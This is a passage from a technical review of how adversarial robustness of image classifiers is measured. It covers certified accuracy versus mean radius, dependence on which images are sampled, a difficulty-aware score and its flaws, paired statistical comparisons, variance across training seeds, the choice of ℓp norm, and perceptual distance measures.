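The other proposal is to report certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each. The table does this for CIFAR-10 with the results of Sun and colleagues, choosing among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1:

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
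| MACER | 78.7% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Recipe | 76.6% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

The recipe built to exploit the ACR also comes first in the table at every radius above zero. It loses a lot of accuracy on hard images at a given noise level, but an evaluator who cares about small radii can switch to a smaller σ, where it loses less. The loss still shows at radius zero, where Gaussian training leads by almost five points.

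No single classifier achieves a whole row of this table, since each row combines up to three noise levels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes a single system that uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. With an existing classifier and no further training, the system certified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 19.9% at 1.0. Picking the best fixed σ separately for each radius gave 57.0% and 28.6%, but those figures do not describe a single classifier.

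### What smoothing papers report now

Many recent papers report certified accuracy at several radii. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) uses these accuracies to compare a new method with nine earlier ones, including MACER. *CEAR* (2026) and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) report them for several noise levels. The 2025 criticism can't be the only reason for this change, since Sun and colleagues mention earlier papers that already avoided the ACR.

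*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies numerical predictions such as a person's age, still reports a mean certified radius. It also reports the model's error at each noise level, so readers can see that more noise increases the mean radius but makes the age estimates less accurate.

The number of copies also still varies, mainly because each copy adds computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for one of its CIFAR-100 experiments.

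Replacing the mean with a median doesn't solve the problem if N is small. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to records of network traffic, uses 200 copies and reports a median certified radius alongside certified accuracy. On one dataset the median was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. These values equal the cap for 200 copies with α = 0.001, so the median doubles with σ. A constant classifier would have the same three medians if more than half of the records belonged to the class it always predicts.

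## How the result depends on which images are used

A robustness summary depends on the images as well as the classifier. Even a perfect classifier has small radii on some images, because its decision boundary must lie where the true classes meet, and some images are close to it. For example, a handwritten 4 that is almost closed at the top needs only a small change to become a 9. If the classifier then answers "9", this still counts as a failure, because the answer is compared with the original label.

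Suppose a classifier labels every unperturbed image correctly and has a radius of 0.1 on every hard image and 0.9 on every easy one. On a validation set with 20% hard images, its mean radius is 0.74, its median is 0.9 and its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 80%. On a set with 80% hard images, the same classifier has a mean of 0.26, a median of 0.1 and a robust accuracy of 20%.

### Three requirements for a robustness score

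In 2020 Giraudon and colleagues set out what an ideal robustness score should satisfy:

- **Monotony:** if two classifiers have the same accuracy, and all correctly classified images are farther from the first one's boundary than from the second one's, the first must score at least as high.
- **Separability:** if every correctly classified image lies on the boundary, the score is zero.
- **Subset independence:** the score does not depend on which images from the dataset we use to compute it.

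The mean and the smallest radius satisfy monotony and separability but not subset independence. Removing the most vulnerable image usually changes the smallest radius. The mean is steadier, but one image can still decide a ranking. In our earlier ten-image example, models A and B have mean radii of 0.56 and 0.72, so B ranks first. If we leave out the last image, where their radii are 0.8 and 2.5, the means become 0.53 and 0.52, and A ranks first.

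Giraudon and colleagues argue that a set biased towards easy or hard images makes comparing models a very weak statistical test, even if every model is tested on the same images. The example supports them, because B's lead comes entirely from three images.

Mean robustness on a subset of images can differ from the population mean because of random variation or selection bias. The error from random variation shrinks as the sample grows. If we select easy images, the mean stays too high however many we use.

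### How the loss predicts the radius

Giraudon and colleagues wanted to correct each radius for the difficulty of its image. They measured difficulty by the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In two-class logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the loss determines the radius exactly.

Let s be the correct class's lead over the other class. Softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the loss is

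ℓ = log(1 + e^(−s)).

Solving for the lead gives

s = −log(e^ℓ − 1), which Giraudon and colleagues call g(ℓ).

For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 radius is the lead divided by the length of β, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. For every correctly classified image, therefore,

r = g(ℓ) / ‖β‖₂.

The two-pixel linear classifier from earlier had a lead of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 5. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.474. Putting this loss into g returns the lead of 0.5, and dividing by 5 gives the same radius as before, 0.1.

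With K classes, the loss only limits the radius to a range. Let N be the length of the weight difference between the correct class and the class across the nearest boundary. If that class is also the runner-up, then

g(ℓ)/N ≤ r ≤ (g(ℓ) + log(K − 1))/N.

Giraudon and colleagues print the two bounds the other way round, but their proof gives the order used here. With ten classes, log(K − 1) is 2.2. For an easy image with p = 0.9999, g is 9.2, and the upper bound is only 24% above the lower one. For a hard image with p = 0.6, g is 0.41, and the upper bound is more than six times the lower one. The loss is therefore least informative about the radii of hard images.

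### The difficulty-aware score

The difficulty-aware score divides each radius by g before averaging:

score = (1/n) · Σ r(x) / g(ℓ(x)).

In two-class logistic regression, every correctly classified image contributes 1/‖β‖₂ and every misclassified one contributes zero, so the score is accuracy/‖β‖₂. The score depends somewhat on the images, because accuracy is lower on a hard subset. It is independent of them only if we exclude the misclassified ones.

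The score is better understood as the average ratio of radius to g. Giraudon and colleagues describe it as the expected radius when we pick images with probability proportional to 1/g, but the formula doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, which is needed to make the probabilities add up to 1. If it did, the result for correctly classified images would be the harmonic mean of their radii, which does depend on the images.

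There is no such proof for deep networks, so Giraudon and colleagues tested the relationship experimentally. For a logistic regression on MNIST, a straight line in g explained 93% of the variation in the radii of 100 validation images. They also saw a roughly linear trend, with some outliers, for LeNet5 on MNIST and for ResNet18, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10.

They then took 100 random validation images for each deep network, sorted them by loss and compared the 50 easiest with the 50 hardest. The relative variation is the difference between the two results divided by their sum.

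| Network | Measure | Relative variation | Larger result ÷ smaller result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | mean radius | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | difficulty-aware score | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | mean radius | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | difficulty-aware score | 0.12 | 1.3 |

The correction removes most of the difference between easy and hard images. For LeNet5 it overcorrects slightly, so the hard images score higher. But this test favours the score, because it splits the images by the same loss that the score corrects for. Splitting them by class, for example, would be a harder test.

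The radii are also rough estimates. Giraudon and colleagues searched for each one by trying up to 5,000 random directions at a given distance, which is a poor way to find the nearest failure. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels, the best of 5,000 random directions typically gives a distance more than seven times the true radius. This factor is about the same for every image, so a straight-line relationship for logistic regression would remain a straight line. For deep networks, we can't assume that the true radii follow the same line.

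### What happens when we double the logits

The logits are the class scores that go into softmax. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on any image, so it should not change a robustness score either.

Rescaling the logits changes the difficulty-aware score. In the two-pixel example, doubling the logits raises the lead from 0.5 to 1.0 and ‖β‖₂ from 5 to 10. The radius is still 0.1, but the image's contribution to the score falls from 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.1/1.0 = 0.1. In two-class logistic regression, doubling the logits halves the whole score. Dividing them by a million, as Croce and Hein did to expose gradient masking, would multiply the score by a million.

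The score can therefore violate monotonicity. Take two images from different classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). One classifier has a vertical boundary halfway between them, so both radii are 1. A second classifier has a boundary through the same midpoint, tilted by 45 degrees, so both radii are 0.71. If the classifiers' weight vectors have lengths 4 and 2, respectively, their scores are 0.25 and 0.5. The second classifier scores twice as high although it is less robust on both images.

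Giraudon and colleagues say that monotony holds whatever weights we give the images. That is true for weights fixed in advance, but here each classifier's confidence determines the weights. They also motivate the score by noting that 1/‖β‖₂ is the margin of a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep its boundary far from the training images. This is true because a support vector machine fixes the scale of its output at the images nearest the boundary, which logistic regression does not do.

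With more than two classes, g can also be negative for an image that the classifier gets right. Since g equals log(p/(1 − p)), it is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below that, and a classifier can be right with p = 0.4 if two other classes have 0.3 each. Then g is −0.41, and a radius of 0.1 contributes −0.25 to the score, so a larger radius would make the score worse. At p = 0.501, g is only 0.004, and the same radius contributes 25, which would add 0.025 to the average over a set of 1,000 images.

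These problems matter when we compare networks that differ in confidence. On 60 CIFAR-10 images, Giraudon and colleagues found that the mean radius was three times as large for an adversarially trained network (7.1) as for one with standard training (2.4), while the difficulty-aware score was six times as large (1.49 versus 0.25). The extra factor of two probably comes from the adversarially trained network's lower confidence, which makes g smaller, rather than from greater distance to the boundary.

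The score may still help to check one network on different sets of images, if g is well above zero for every image the network classifies correctly. To compare networks, we could instead measure each image's difficulty with one reference network and use the same weights for every model. This would restore monotonicity, but the weighted mean would again depend somewhat on the images.

### How much random selection matters

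Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the average perturbation size varies between random sets of images. They started with the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (38% of the set) that seven networks all classified correctly. They ran three attacks on each image using one network, and kept the smallest perturbation that also fooled another. These distances show the effect of choosing different images, although they are not radii.

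They then drew 1,000 images at random, a common number in such studies, and repeated this 10,000 times. The highest and lowest averages differed by up to 1.01 in ℓ2 and 0.03, or about 8/255, in ℓ∞.

These are the highest and lowest averages from 10,000 draws. If the averages follow a bell curve, these two should lie about 7.7 standard errors apart, which implies a standard error of about 0.13 in ℓ2. Two random draws would then typically differ by about 0.15. A researcher who draws one random set is unlikely to see a difference of 1.01, but one who tries many sets and reports the most favourable could come much closer to it.

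Deliberately selecting images can have a larger effect. For 9,615 of the images, simple noise or a change in contrast made at least one network misclassify the image. PGD perturbations made with the ResNet-50 network also fooled VGG-16 on 51% of these fragile images but only 15% of the rest.

Ozbulak and colleagues found that an image's class probabilities partly predict how fragile it is. The perturbation tends to be smaller when the second-highest probability is closer to the highest, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.64 in ℓ2. Removing the images with the most extreme probability ratios reduced the largest difference between draws from 1.01 to 0.71, but the result then describes only images of moderate difficulty. Using a larger random sample reduces the variation without this drawback.

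The result also depends on the mix of classes. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues verified three MNIST networks on 100 test images of each digit. Within each network, the radii differed significantly between many pairs of digits. One network could also be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit, so changing the share of each digit could change how the networks rank. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the share of each class in advance.

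### How radii are distributed

If radii followed a known distribution, a small sample would be enough to estimate the whole curve. Bosman and colleagues (2025) found that a log-normal distribution was consistent with the radii for 11 of 12 MNIST networks with standard training. They used up to 100 training and 100 test images per network.

With so few images, a statistical test can miss moderate departures from a log-normal distribution. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 other images for five of the networks, the radii no longer passed the test. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when radii are measured on a grid. The log-normal curve still looked close to the data, so it seems to be a useful approximation for these networks.

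The larger samples also show ordinary sampling error. The network "relu_9_200" had a mean radius of 0.072 on the first 100 images and 0.067 on the other 400. For "net_256x6", the means were 0.071 and 0.069. The network with the larger mean was therefore different in the two samples, although neither network's distribution of radii differed significantly between them.

Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference in robustness between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. However, mean robustness was lower on the test images for ten networks and the same to three decimal places for the other two. All the networks were tested on the same images, so these results aren't independent, and the 100 test images may have been slightly harder. Samples this small can't rule out a modest gap between training and test images. In the study of individual digits, which used about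 1,000 images from each set, the difference was significant for one of the three networks.

The same images tend to be fragile for different networks. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and only 0.39 on test images, though they describe it as generally strong. On the test images, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 across pairs. It tended to be higher between networks of similar design.

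Adversarial training often changed the shape of the distribution. For the fully connected MNIST network "nn", the log-normal curve passed the test after standard training but failed after two kinds of adversarial training. For a road-sign network, the curve passed only after adversarial training. Many of these results rest on lower bounds with wide verification gaps, so the true radii may be distributed differently. An evaluator should check that a log-normal distribution fits a new network before assuming it.

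### Comparing two models on the same images

The same images tend to be fragile for both models, so we should compare the models image by image. For each image, we subtract one model's radius from the other's, then average the differences. An image that is fragile for both models has a small radius for each, and much of this shared effect cancels in the subtraction.

The standard error measures how much the average difference would vary between random samples. If the two models' radii have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, it is

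√((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / n).

For example, suppose we test two models on 1,000 images drawn at random from a much larger set. Their mean radii are 0.500 and 0.475, and both standard deviations are 0.30. The 95% interval is the difference of 0.025 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

| Images | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random 1,000 for each model | 0.0134 | −0.001 to 0.051 |
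| The same 1,000, correlation 0.4 | 0.0104 | 0.005 to 0.045 |
| The same 1,000, correlation 0.8 | 0.0060 | 0.013 to 0.037 |

We can be confident that the first model has the higher mean if both models are tested on the same images, but not if they are tested on separate images, because the interval then includes zero. A correlation of 0.4 is close to the average that Bosman and colleagues found on test images, although theirs was a correlation of ranks. Separate samples would need about 1,670 images per model to match the precision of a paired comparison at a correlation of 0.4, and 5,000 at a correlation of 0.8.

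Ten images are far too few to tell whether model A or model B is more robust. If we pair their radii by image, B's mean is 0.16 higher than A's, with a standard error of 0.25 on the difference, so the data are consistent with a clear lead for either model.

For medians and other summaries without a simple formula, we can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 images from the 1,000 tested, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
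2. Keep both models' radii for each chosen image, and compute the difference between the two medians.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The bootstrap is unsuitable for the smallest radius, because no resample can contain a radius smaller than the observed minimum.

The difference in robust accuracy between two models depends only on the images on which they disagree. For example, the best and third-best ImageNet networks of Scionis and colleagues were one percentage point apart, which is ten of the 1,000 images. If both were tested on the same images, this difference would be significant at the 95% level only if the networks disagreed on fewer than about 26 of them, and two different networks probably disagree on more.

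In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues developed confidence intervals for a low percentile of the radii, such as the fifth. One version assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, and the other makes no assumption about their distribution. With 200 images, the second version gives an interval for the fifth percentile from the 5th to the 17th smallest radius in the sample, with about 95% confidence.

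They tested both versions on three MNIST networks and called one network more robust only when the two intervals did not overlap. When the networks really differed, the intervals separated with about 100 images under the log-normal assumption and at least 200 without it. This rule is cautious and ignores the correlation between the networks' radii on the same images, so a paired comparison might need fewer images. The log-normal version is risky for adversarially trained networks, whose radii often don't follow that distribution.

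### Variation between training runs

A narrow interval over images applies only to the two networks tested. Retraining the same design with a different random seed can give a very different result. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, a verifier proved the networks robust on an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

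The curve is very steep around this budget, with the average share falling from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. The networks also had ordinary training, and networks trained for robustness may vary less. Even so, none of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed reported a confidence interval, and the largest improvement among them was 9.85 points.

Le and Cao also asked whether a network that does well on one set of images does well on another. They split the 100 test images into two halves and compared the ten networks' results on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 at every budget. On photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, it fell as low as 0.31.

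Robustness on Mars images may still carry over to new ones despite the low correlation. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars networks were also much closer together, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points at that budget, and a share measured on 50 images can be off by about 7 points. Larger sets of images would show more clearly which of these networks is best. Showing that one training method is better than another would also require several networks trained by each method.

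## The choice of norm and the scale of the data

Even for one trained network and one fixed set of images, a radius depends on how we measure the perturbation. Take a perturbation that changes every number in an image by 8/255. The table gives its size on three datasets, with ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels:

| Dataset | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 24.6 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
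| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

If a perturbation changes every input value by the same fixed amount, its ℓ∞ size doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Its ℓ2 size grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, and its ℓ1 size grows linearly. An ℓ2 radius of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about nine levels out of 255 on MNIST but by less than one level on ImageNet, so we can't compare raw ℓ2 radii from different datasets. Evaluators partly allow for this when they set budgets. For example, Scionis and colleagues use ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, which come to 2.3 and 2.0 levels per value.

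A radius in one norm also tells us little about the radius in another. For any perturbation r of d numbers,

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖r‖∞.

A CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 could therefore have an ℓ2 radius anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74. Real attacks do produce perturbations that are the same size in one norm and very different in another. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares pairs of ImageNet perturbations with equal ℓ1 size. The ℓ∞ size was 0.016 when the attack had to keep the change to each pixel value within 4/255, and 0.457, about 29 times as large, without that cap.

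### Rankings under different norms

Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 networks separately under each norm, using the Defense Optimality Index, which orders networks by mean radius. These are the ranks of seven of them:

| Network | Norms used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
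| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ and in the bottom half under the other three norms. At the standard budgets, it classifies 66.7% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack but 7.8% under ℓ1 attack. C8 classifies 35.7% correctly under ℓ∞ and 51.7% under ℓ1. Under ℓ2, the two networks have almost the same accuracy, 62.7% for C6 and 62.2% for C8.

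These networks differ in design as well as in training norm, so the table mixes the two effects. C10 and C11 give a cleaner comparison because the same team built both as ResNet-18 networks. C10, trained for ℓ∞, does better under ℓ∞, and C11, trained for ℓ2, does better under the other three norms.

C9 was trained for several norms at once but does not rank high under all of them. Of the seven, C12 has the steadiest rank across norms, although it was trained only for ℓ∞.

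The ranks agree much better on ImageNet. Three networks from one team, I4, I9 and I10, rank between first and fourth under all four norms. All ten ImageNet networks were trained for ℓ∞, which removes one source of disagreement. That can't fully explain the better agreement, because among the 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained solely for ℓ∞, C6 still drops from first under ℓ∞ to tenth under ℓ2. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, since ten of the 12 have ℓ2 scores between 54% and 61%.

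### Same curve, different crossings

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the robustness curve, because the dual norm that divides each image's lead is the same for every image. Risse and colleagues state this for the robust error E at budget ε under two norms p₁ and p₂, with dual norms q₁ and q₂:

E under ℓp₁ at ε = E under ℓp₂ at c·ε, where c = ‖w‖q₁ / ‖w‖q₂.

The mean, the median and the smallest radius all change by the same factor. But the factor depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves can stretch by different amounts. Risse and colleagues give an example in which two curves cross under ℓ2 and not under ℓ∞. We can build a similar one with two images and two classifiers that label both correctly:

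| Classifier | Weights | ℓ2 radii | ℓ∞ radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −4) | 0.28 and 0.42 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
| Second | (5, 0) | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.50 |

The first classifier's ℓ∞ radii are 5/7 of its ℓ2 radii. The second uses only one pixel, so its radii are the same under both norms. Under ℓ2, the first is more robust at a budget of 0.26 and the second at 0.45. Under ℓ∞, the second is at least as robust as the first at every budget.

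The stretching rule doesn't hold for deep networks, and their curves can also change shape. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, Risse and colleagues tested a network trained with the maximum-margin penalty for ℓ2 against one trained for all norms. The ℓ2 network was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

### Comparing a radius with the distance between classes

To judge whether a radius is large, we need something to compare it with. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the distance from each image to the nearest image of the other class, averaged over the m training images:

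κ = (1/m) · Σᵢ min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, where the minimum is over all xⱼ with a different label from xᵢ.

If a two-class classifier labels all m images correctly, it gives xᵢ and the nearest image of the other class different labels. The radius at xᵢ therefore can't exceed the distance between them, and the mean radius can't exceed κ.

Fawzi and colleagues measured κ for two tasks, after scaling every image to an ℓ2 length of 1. It was 0.72 for telling handwritten 4s from 5s and 0.39 for telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They then estimated the mean radius of several support vector machines, some with curved boundaries:

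| Classifier | Digits: mean radius | Share of κ | Photographs: mean radius | Share of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 11% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Cubic polynomial | 0.24 | 33% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Narrow radial basis function | 0.32 | 44% | 0.06 | 15% |

The linear classifier is twice as robust on digits as on photographs when measured by raw radius, but about equally fragile on both when the radius is taken relative to κ. The most flexible classifier is still more robust on digits than on photographs relative to κ, but by a factor of three instead of five.

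Fawzi and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that a perturbation no longer than κ/10 does not change the true label. κ also depends on the sample, because adding images can only bring the nearest one closer. The samples differed in size, with 2,000 training images for the digit task and 1,000 for the photograph task.

### A limit set by the average images

For linear classifiers there is a stricter limit. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average images of two equally common classes. If the classifier makes no errors, its mean radius is half the difference between its average scores on the two classes, divided by ‖w‖₂. This gives

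mean radius = ½ · w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖w‖₂ ≤ ½ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂.

Fawzi and colleagues call the right-hand side a measure of distinguishability. No training method can give an error-free linear classifier a mean radius larger than this measure, which was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, less than a fifth of κ in both cases. Individual aeroplanes and cars differ a lot, but the average aeroplane and the average car are blurred and look similar.

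Classification errors loosen the bound quickly. If the classifier has no constant term, an error rate of R adds 2MR to the bound, where M is the greatest length of any image, here 1. The linear classifier for photographs got 14.5% of its training images wrong, which adds at least 0.29 and raises the bound to 0.35 or more. The bound is then nearly κ, so it no longer explains much.

A toy example from the same paper distinguishes a classifier's fragility from the difficulty of its task. The images have 2 × 2 pixels and show either a vertical or a horizontal line. The vertical ones are also brighter by 0.05 per pixel, and the horizontal ones slightly darker. A linear classifier that uses total brightness can classify the images perfectly, but its mean radius is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that uses the line's direction is also perfect, and its mean radius is 0.71.

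In this example, every vertical image is 1.43 away from every horizontal one. Two images with different labels can't both have a radius of more than half the distance between them, because the image halfway between them would need both labels. A perfect classifier therefore can't have a mean radius above about 0.71, and the quadratic one practically reaches this limit.

For quadratic classifiers in general, Fawzi and colleagues derive limits of 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. Both limits are above κ, so they don't constrain an error-free classifier. The paper leaves a bound for deep networks to future work.

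### Budgets and the closest pair of images

Risse and colleagues apply the same idea to budgets. For each dataset, they found how close two images with different labels can be, using 10,000 images scaled to values between 0 and 1. The last two columns compare the ℓ∞ distance with a budget researchers have used:

| Dataset | Smallest ℓ1 distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | ℓ∞ budget | Share of ℓ∞ distance |
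|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.2 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.9 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 28% |
| German road signs | 31.5 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 4/255 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 130.8 | 3.61 | 0.27 | 8/255 | 12% |

A budget of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST because turning one digit into another almost always requires changing at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white. No classifier could meet the same budget on road signs.

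Risse and colleagues say that a classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the perturbation budget reaches the smallest distance between classes. But the conflict starts at half that distance, because a point midway between two images of different classes is then within the budget of both. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for road signs, so a budget of 8/255 is well below the limit for CIFAR-10 but close to it for road signs.

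The table also shows why dividing by √d is not enough. CIFAR-10 images have almost four times as many dimensions as MNIST images, so after dividing, an ℓ2 radius of 1 would be almost twice as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. Yet the closest images of different classes are about equally far apart in the two datasets, probably because MNIST digits have strong contrast.

Distances between existing images can make a perturbation budget look safer than it is. Changing only a few pixels may turn a 4 into a 9, even if every 9 in the dataset is much farther away. The smallest distance also depends on a single pair of images, one of which might be mislabelled.

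### Which norm is the fairer test?

In a 2015 lecture, Ian Goodfellow argued for using ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2 on MNIST. An ℓ2 budget of 3.96 allows a natural 3 to become a natural 7, but an ℓ∞ budget of 3.96/√784, or 0.14, does not. Fawzi and colleagues object that this comparison favours ℓ∞, because the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ cube and has a far larger volume. They suggest comparing regions of equal volume. In high dimensions, an ℓ∞ budget of ε then corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 0.48·ε·√d. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.84, which is larger than the usual 0.5.

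They still expect ℓ∞ to suit MNIST better, since its images are almost black and white. For low-contrast images, ℓ2 can be the better choice. In their toy set of pale sports balls, no pixel differs by as much as 0.11 between any two images, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.11 allows a perturbation that turns an image of a basketball into one of a football. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume excludes that perturbation.

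### What people notice

Many researchers also want a small norm to mean that people won't notice the change. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception well.

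They then tested the assumption on photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation, which ranged from changing a single colour value to changing every value in the image and included two attacks on a network. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

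If a norm matched perception, people would start to notice every kind of perturbation at the same size. Sen and colleagues divided the largest median threshold by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1:

| Photograph | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 | 143 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Macaw | 499,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

The ℓ1 ratios are enormous in large part because the perturbations range from changing one value to changing 268,203. A narrower test in the preprint, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), is more convincing. Two perturbations of the cat image each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, one at random positions and the other around the eyes. People noticed the first at a median change of 62 levels and the second at 37. Every ℓp norm assigns the two perturbations the same size when their values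 change by the same number of levels, so no choice of p can explain the difference.

A budget of eight levels can be too strict for one perturbation and too loose for another, even with the same observers. When Sen and colleagues changed a small box in the middle of the cat picture, people didn't notice the change until it reached 35 levels, but the network classified the cat as a lynx from 20 levels. An eight-level test would miss this failure. People noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation on the panda at only four levels.

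The study used only three photographs, and participants could step back to the original at any time, which a real inspector often can't do. Other evidence points the same way, though:

- In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each picked the 20 most perturbed-looking of 40 images, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. Everyone had to pick half the images, so the percentages compare attacks and aren't detection rates.
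- *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) drops norm limits and alters colours or textures. Asked which of two pictures was real, workers chose the altered one 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell.
- *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but has a large ℓp size.

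### Perceptual distances as a substitute

The most common substitute is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which feeds both images to a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how perceptible people found adversarial changes from several kinds of attack. LPIPS tracked human judgement better than ℓ2 did even when its network was untrained.

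LPIPS gives a rough sense of how much a perturbation of 8/255 changes a picture's appearance. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at that budget had a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* warns that a low LPIPS doesn't prove that people can't see a change.

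A distance computed by a network can also perform poorly. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 and got ratios from 355 to 854, far worse than with ℓ2. The attacks in their study targeted this same network, and an attack that changes a network's answer probably also changes its internal responses a great deal, even if a person can barely see the change. LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which may make it less sensitive to this problem.

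Buzhinsky and colleagues measure distance between the short lists of numbers that a generative model turns into images. A small change to such a list alters the image in a plausible way, for example by changing an object's shape. Classifiers that did well on this measure tended to have high ordinary accuracy rather than high ℓp robustness. The measure therefore seems to capture a different property and can't simply replace the norms.

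### The case for keeping the norms

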